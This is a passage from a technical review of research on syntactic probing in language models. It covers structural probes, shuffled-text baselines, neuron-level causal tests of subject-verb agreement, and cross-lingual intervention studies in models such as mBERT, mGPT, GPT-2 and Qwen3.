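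Sinha and colleagues conclude that word co-occurrence explains much of the success of masked models. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, reply that models trained on shuffled text retain information about the original word order. One reason is that shuffling whole words keeps the pieces of a split word in sequence. But some order information survived even when words were split before shuffling, because sentence length and word frequency are statistically related. Shuffled models are therefore not a completely order-free baseline.

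*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* applies a structural probe to the fully shuffled model and finds a far larger gap, with UUAS peaking at 9.3%, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base. The paper concludes that co-occurrence alone does not produce recoverable trees. However, 9.3% is suspiciously low. A random tree over $n$ words contains any given link with probability $2/n$, so random trees would average 10% on 20-word sentences, and linking neighbouring words scores nearly 49% on this kind of text. A linear parsing probe also reached 57.2% UAS on the same model. Differences between the two probes could explain the discrepancy, but a technical fault is also possible and worth ruling out.

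The shuffled model's UUAS stays between 8.4% and 9.3% from the embeddings to the last layer, so it has no meaningful peak. If the measurement is sound, co-occurrence does not explain the middle-layer peak either. Sinha and colleagues do not report parsing scores by layer. Their results show that a powerful probe can produce a high score from almost any vectors, which casts more doubt on the height of a curve than on the position of its peak.

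### Distance, tree depth and interfering nouns

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tests which properties of a sentence cause probes to fail. The study trained structural and polar probes on the English Web Treebank, then tested them on the treebank and on 80,000 generated sentences. The table summarises how the properties affected probe performance on subject-verb links in the generated sentences.

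| Property | How the researchers varied it | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear distance | adverbs between subject and verb | about 40 points lower at a distance of three words |
| Tree depth | clauses nested inside one another, with the innermost subject next to its verb | a drop of similar size |
| Interfering noun | a phrase such as "to the cabinet" after the subject | more wrong parses than correct ones |
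| Word predictability | more and less expected subjects and verbs | small and inconsistent |

In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet". It makes more errors when the two nouns have the same number, and when the verb has the wrong form. The distance between subject and verb matters more than tree depth when the two conflict. In nested clauses such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the inner subjects are deeper in the tree but closer to their verbs, and the probe links them more accurately.

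The treebank sentences gave the same ranking. For words ten links below the root, the probe did no better than the model's raw vectors without any training. The researchers suggest that the probes learn a bias towards short links because most links in the training data join neighbouring words. They also consider that the models may instead encode syntax non-linearly, or fail to encode some of it. The polar probe, which also learns labels, lost accuracy more slowly with distance than the structural probe.

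The weak effect of predictability suggests that probes should be more accurate on nonsense than on long dependencies. The modest drops on nonce treebanks fit this better than the large drops on Jabberwocky sentences do, perhaps because invented words lack the familiar vectors that real words have even in unexpected places.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* used only layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. That layer is proportionally deeper in BERT-large than in the other two. Interfering nouns caused somewhat fewer errors in BERT-large, which the researchers attribute to the model's access to words on both sides, but the difference in relative depth could also contribute. With only one layer per model, the study cannot show whether the bias towards short links changes with depth.

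### Scores for each relation

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, from August 2026, trains one structural probe at each depth in five models and calculates the share of correct links for each of 42 grammatical relations. It uses the same treebank and probe design throughout, so neither alone can explain differences between the models' peaks.

| Model | Type | Best point | Relative depth | UUAS (%) |
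|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked | between layers 7 and 8 of 12 | about 0.6 | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | trained to detect replaced tokens | layer 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 78.8 |
| ModernBERT-base | masked | between layers 14 and 15 of 22 | about 0.66 | 76.2 |
| GPT-2 | autoregressive | between layers 7 and 8 of 12 | about 0.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-J | autoregressive | layer 8 of 28 | 0.29 | 78.3 |

GPT-J is a clear exception to the middle-layer peak. But if its curve is nearly flat, the exact position of the maximum means little. The study also has only one probe per point, so it cannot measure random variation.

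The researchers also tested whether rescaling GPT-2's vectors before probing affects the results. The vectors grow in length towards the output, and rescaling them changes the distances between words. Rescaling moved GPT-2's peak by only half a layer and lowered its best UUAS from 77.6% to 77.4%. Differences above 1.5 percentage points appeared only at the deepest points in the model, so rescaling matters more for the final layers than for the peak.

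The study also estimates how much distance and varied heads lower a relation's score. With the other predictors held constant, doubling the distance between head and dependent costs about 17 points in BERT-base and 13 in GPT-J. The researchers measure the diversity of a relation's heads as

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's links that have word $x$ as head, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity between two words, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads give a diversity of 1 bit if they are completely different, and 0 bits if they are interchangeable. In BERT-base, each extra bit of diversity lowers the score by about 8 points. Together with the spread of distances, these properties account for 74% of the variation between relations. The effects have the same direction in all five models. The researchers see the effect of diversity as a limit on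 how abstractly the models represent syntax, since a fully abstract relation should not depend on which words it joins.

The share of long dependency links in a treebank can also move the peak, because deeper layers are better at recovering them. Suppose a probe recovers 90% of short links and 30% of long ones from an earlier layer, and 87% and 40% from a later layer. In a treebank where 90% of links are short, the earlier layer scores higher overall, at 84.0% to 82.3%. In one where 60% are short, the later layer scores higher, at 68.2% to 66.0%.

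In mBERT, this effect seems to be small. Its best layer for trees was 7 or 8 in all 11 languages Chi and colleagues tested, although the share of links between neighbouring words differed widely between languages. There is no comparable set of layer curves for multilingual autoregressive models, so the mix of links could matter more for them. Reporting results for short and long links separately at each layer would avoid the problem.

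### Predicting the vectors from the syntax

A probe can show that a tree is readable without showing how much of the vector is devoted to it. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a model's vectors from known properties of each word. They measure the share of variation it fails to explain:

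$$\mathrm{UV}=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}$$

The regression's error is measured as the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the total variation in the vectors. Refitting the regression without the syntactic properties shows how much they add beyond the other properties. If syntax appeared readable only because it correlates with word identity, removing the syntactic properties should make no difference.

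In BERT-base, removing either the syntactic or the lexical properties increased the unexplained share at every layer, so syntax contributes something that static word vectors do not. The lexical properties contributed more, but this ranking is uncertain because they also had more dimensions. In a check on a speech model, cutting the lexical properties from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their contribution to 57% of its original size.

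The syntactic properties also include a word's position and the length of the sentence, which are not strictly syntactic and could account for part of the contribution. They include each word's dependency label and depth in the tree but not its head, so the result is closer to DepProbe's label scores than to its link scores.

A probe can recover information that contributes little to a model's vectors. Shen and colleagues found that in the top layers of a speech model retrained to identify speakers, a probe could still recognise speech sounds, although these sounds explained almost none of the variation in the vectors. If the same happens to syntax near the output of a language model, the encoding and decoding curves will have different shapes, and possibly different peaks. Shen and colleagues tested three masked text models but no autoregressive one. Running the encoding probe on mGPT would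 show whether syntax explains a smaller share of the variation in its final layers, even though its DepProbe scores barely fall there.

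## Do the models use the syntax that probes find?

A probe score shows that information can be read from a layer, but later layers may not use it. Suppose one coordinate of a vector is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. A probe would recover the subject's number perfectly. But if no later layer used that coordinate, flipping its sign would not affect the model's choice between "eat" and "eats".

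To test whether a model uses syntactic information, researchers change that information inside the running model and measure how the output changes. Eisape and colleagues did this by editing GPT-2's parse states. Most other studies look at subject-verb agreement, where the correct verb form depends on one link in the dependency tree.

### Changing one neuron

Mueller and colleagues tested agreement in mBERT and in the 24-layer version of XGLM with 564 million parameters. A "neuron" in their study is one dimension of the vector at one layer. mBERT has 9,984 neurons and XGLM has 25,600, counting those in the embeddings.

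One of their examples is "The doctor near the cars", followed by a gap for "observes" or "observe". They divide the probability of the wrong form by the probability of the correct one. Suppose this ratio is 0.2, and that changing "doctor" to "doctors" raises it to 5. They then run the original sentence again but set a single neuron to the value it had with "doctors". If the ratio rises to 0.25, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.25/0.2 − 1 = 0.25. The total effect of changing the noun is 5/0.2 − 1 = 24. In general, if $y$ is the original ratio and $y_z$ the ratio after changing neuron $z$, the indirect effect is the average over sentences and verbs:

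$$\mathrm{NIE}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_z}{y}-1\right]$$

A positive value means that the neuron helps the verb agree with the subject.

The method comes from Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, who applied it to GPT-2 and two other English models. In GPT-2, they found two patterns across the layers:

- When the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effect keeps growing towards the top layer.
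- When anything separates them, even one adverb, the effect peaks at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then falls to zero at the top.

Mueller and colleagues translated the sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and also found that mBERT and XGLM show one pattern when the subject and verb are adjacent and another when they are not. The layer-by-layer curves for different languages are more alike in these models than in separate monolingual ones. Mueller and colleagues plot the curves but do not state at which layers they peak.

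Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has separate mechanisms for short and long distances between subject and verb. The location of the changed neuron could also explain part of the difference. If it belongs to the subject's vector, a change in the top layer cannot reach a verb further along, because no attention step remains to carry it there. When the verb comes next, GPT-2 predicts it from the subject's vector, so even a change in the top layer affects the prediction. XLNet predicts each word at that word's position, and its effects approach zero in the final layer in every construction, as this explanation implies. But mBERT also predicts words at their own positions and still shows two patterns, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

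### Shared neurons and shared subspaces

To see whether languages use the same neurons, Mueller and colleagues listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each language and construction. In XGLM, the lists for different languages overlapped significantly for every construction, although most agreement neurons were specific to one language. In mBERT, the overlap was significant only for sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, compared with other long-distance sentences.

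In both models, the neurons for different English constructions overlapped. The shared neurons hardly overlapped with those for common word pairs such as "coaxial cable" or for plausible combinations such as "red apple", so they do not simply track which words go together.

The low overlap in mBERT is compatible with the syntactic subspace that probes found across its languages, because a direction in that subspace can combine hundreds of neurons. If two languages encoded number along almost the same direction, with nearly equal weight on all 768 dimensions, a probe would transfer well between them. But small differences in weight would decide which 30 neurons rank highest in each language, so the two lists might share few neurons. The probes also measured distances in whole trees, while the neuron test covers only agreement.

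In mBERT, longer lists of neurons from a single layer do overlap across languages. In *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, De Varda and Marelli (2023) trained linear classifiers in English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian to tell from a verb's vector whether the verb agrees with its subject. They then compared the 100 neurons with the largest weights in each language. By chance, two lists would share an average of 13 neurons, and all five would share an average of 0.03.

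| Model | Subject and verb | Best layer | Accuracy (%) | Overlap of two languages, relative to chance | Neurons shared by all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | adjacent | 8 of 12 | 87.1 | 1.9 times | 3 |
| mBERT | far apart | 9 of 12 | 95.1 | 2.2 times | 4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | adjacent | 7 of 12 | 80.9 | 2.2 times | 6 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | far apart | 7 of 12 | 98.8 | 3.3 times | 10 |

They also correlated the classifiers' weights for all neurons between languages. The correlation was highest at layer 8 in mBERT and at layer 7 or 8 in XLM-RoBERTa, and it was lower in the deepest layers. Ranking neurons without a classifier gave similar results.

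The shared neurons are not decisive on their own. The most consistent one in mBERT, in layer 9, distinguished correct from incorrect agreement with only 59% accuracy on average. De Varda and Marelli also set each of the four best candidates to zero, one at a time, in the classifiers' input, which changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points in every language. This shows that the layer encodes agreement redundantly, but it does not test whether mBERT's own predictions depend on these neurons, because the model had already computed the layer when they were removed.

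Mueller and colleagues came closer to such a test by changing progressively larger sets of neurons. For adjacent subjects and verbs in mBERT, the largest effect from any set was about 340, but changing all the neurons together had almost no effect. They conclude that many neurons weakly favour the wrong verb form and cancel out those that favour the correct one, so mBERT's predictions understate its sensitivity to agreement. The figure of 340 needs some caution, because they picked the neurons for their large effects, and changing only some neurons creates vectors that no real sentence would produce.

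### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, models with higher probe scores might make fewer grammatical errors. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models: 21 autoregressive models, 7 bidirectional encoders and 4 encoder-decoders. mBERT and mGPT were not among them.

The researchers measured grammatical accuracy on BLiMP, an English benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in one grammatical point. A model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The researchers then used each model's best probe to parse the acceptable sentences and tested whether the parsing scores predicted BLiMP accuracy across models.

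| Probe | Slope | Adjusted R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe (UUAS) | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Structural probe with rotation and scaling (UUAS) | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Probe that picks each word's head (UAS) | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a 10-point higher UUAS scores only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation between models that the probe explains, which here is at most 5%.

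For subject-verb agreement, all three slopes were slightly negative. The only significant link was between the first two probes and anaphor agreement, such as choosing between "himself" and "herself". This link may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on distances between static word vectors predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

A score for the whole tree could hide a relationship between the model's accuracy and the probe's accuracy on the one link that matters, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual links in four difficult sets. In an agreement pair, for example, they checked whether the probe connected the subject to the verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in about 40% to 60% of cases for most models, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated coin flips.

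UUAS is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will do on minimal pairs. Consistent with this, models trained on shuffled text came much closer to the normal model on parsing than on verb agreement.

But the study does not show that models ignore the trees. BLiMP accuracy varied little between models, so there was little variation for probe scores to predict. A model could also use a tree that a linear probe recovers badly. The researchers did not change any vectors, so they could not directly test whether the models use the trees.

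### Encoding, readout and use

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (September 2026) compares what a model encodes with what it outputs on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", the person leaving is Mary, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call the first object control and the second subject control. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer only for object control.

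The researchers wrote 48 such items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, and measured accuracy in three ways. "Output" is the model's choice between the two names when prompted. "Readout" is the choice that the logit lens gives at earlier layers. The third is a linear probe. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with readout and probe each at its best layer.

| Model | Output | Readout | Probe |
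|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B instruct | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

The probe always scores at least as high as the readout, which always scores at least as high as the output. The paper concludes that models encode more information about control than they use.

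The order of the scores is partly a result of the method. The probe's score is the best over all layers and five combinations of word vectors, while the output's score involves no such selection. With 48 items, guessing has a standard deviation of 7 points, so the best of many probes could reach 60% by chance.

The probe can also succeed by memorising verbs, since "promised" always points to the subject. When the researchers tested probes on verbs missing from the training data, the probes could still detect subject control only in Qwen3-14B, which makes it the one clear case of a model encoding the relation itself. On one type of prompt, Qwen3-14B answered only 58.3% of subject-control items correctly, although the probe reached 100%.

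Even this gap depends on the prompt. When the researchers averaged Qwen3-14B's answers over both orders of the options in a separate check, it got 94% or 96% of subject-control items right, depending on the format. Much of its apparent failure to use the information may therefore come from how the prompt is written.

To find which layers affect the answer, the researchers used activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another. They replaced the vectors for both names and the second verb with those from a similar sentence. The effect is how much more often this corrected a wrong answer when the model had answered the similar sentence correctly than when it had not. The table covers subject-control questions.

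| Model | Best probe layer | Layer with largest patching effect | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 7 of 16 | 9 | 24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 18 of 28 | 18 to 20 | 21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 16 of 28 | 26 | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 17 of 40 | 27 | 19 |

The largest effect is at or near the best probe layer in the base models, but ten layers later in the instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests.

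The match in the base models is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers patched only from the best probe layer upwards and would have missed a larger effect in an earlier layer. The ten-layer gap in Qwen3-14B is also imprecise, since the patching effect stays between about 14 and 19 points from layer 22 to layer 27.

The researchers also moved vectors in Qwen3-0.6B instruct along the direction that the probe had learned, but this had no useful effect at any strength. In this model, then, the direction that lets the probe identify the answer does not control the output. The probe may have learned to recognise verbs instead.

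### Do languages share the mechanisms that affect the output?

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, provide causal evidence on mGPT. They also tested Tiny Aya, another multilingual model, and two Llama-3.2 models. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a direction that changes the model's output, whereas a probe learns one that predicts a label.

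Let $b$ be a vector from "The man near the cabinet" and $s$ the matching vector from "The men near the cabinet". The method replaces only the part of $b$ that lies along a learned direction $a$ of length 1:

$$b'=b+\big((s-b)\cdot a\big)a$$

With $b=(2,5)$, $s=(-3,4)$ and $a=(1,0)$, the new vector is $(-3,5)$. If $a$ encodes number, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The researchers learned a direction for each language, layer and word position, then tested each one in the other languages.

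The study covers 15 languages, though not every construction in each. Besides agreement, it tests whether "he" or "she" matches an earlier name, and it tests filler-gap sentences such as "I know what she saw", where "what" stands for the missing object of "saw". In all four models, directions from one language influenced the output in others more than they did in control tests with unrelated words or constructions. This supports the idea that languages can share a direction even where their most important individual neurons differ, but the study includes no masked models.

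Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax at every word position tested. The effect of belonging to the same language family was less consistent. In mGPT, languages more similar to the rest of the sample tended to show more transfer with the others (correlations of 0.59 to 0.85). The amount of training text was a weaker predictor (0.20 to 0.72). These correlations rest on only 7 to 13 languages. Syntactically similar languages also tend to share more tokens and related words, so the results do not show which kind of similarity matters. Some transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens are not essential.

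Learned directions can overfit. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that results from distributed alignment search fluctuated on new vocabulary, while activation patching, which needs no training, gave consistent results. Boguraev and colleagues checked for overfitting with new output words, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are". Transfer remained clear for agreement, but for filler-gap sentences it was often not significantly above the controls.

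Kumon and Yanaka used patching to compare seven English filler-gap constructions, including questions and relative clauses, in Pythia and Gemma 3 models. The models relied on the same few attention heads for these constructions. Each head computes a separate weighted average within an attention step. In the 16-layer Pythia 1B, the most important heads were in the eighth and tenth layers. Strengthening the components they identified improved accuracy on grammatical judgments, which is good evidence that the model uses them. They found no such shared mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a context such as negation or a question.

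### Do these layers match the probe peaks?

A tree probe reads every word from the same layer, but an intervention changes particular words, and its effect depends on where the model uses the information next. In all four models Boguraev and colleagues tested, including mGPT, the effect is strongest at the first words in early layers, the middle words in middle layers and the last word in late layers. So mGPT's best probe layer for English trees, layer 12 of 24, does not correspond to a single layer where the model uses syntax.

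In other autoregressive models, the layers where probes find syntax partly match the layers where the model uses it. GPT-2's syntax trees are easiest to recover about 60% of the way through the model, close to the upper-middle layers that matter for agreement when the subject and verb are apart. When they are adjacent, layers near the top have the largest effect on agreement. The shared filler-gap heads in Pythia 1B are also near the middle. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) studies agreement in the 18-layer Gemma 2B and finds that attention at layer 13 carries information about the subject to the last word. One attention head there writes the subject's number along a single direction, and later neurons use it to favour the right verb form.

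For masked models, the answer is less certain. Agreement information in mBERT is easiest to decode at layers 8 and 9, close to the peak for syntax trees at layers 6 to 8, but both results measure what can be decoded rather than what the model uses. Mueller and colleagues show that changing mBERT's neurons affects its predictions, but their written results don't say at which layers the effect peaks, so they can't establish whether those layers match the ones found by probes. A more direct test would change mBERT's and mGPT's vectors along the directions that DepProbe uses, one layer at a time, and measure the effect on verb agreement.
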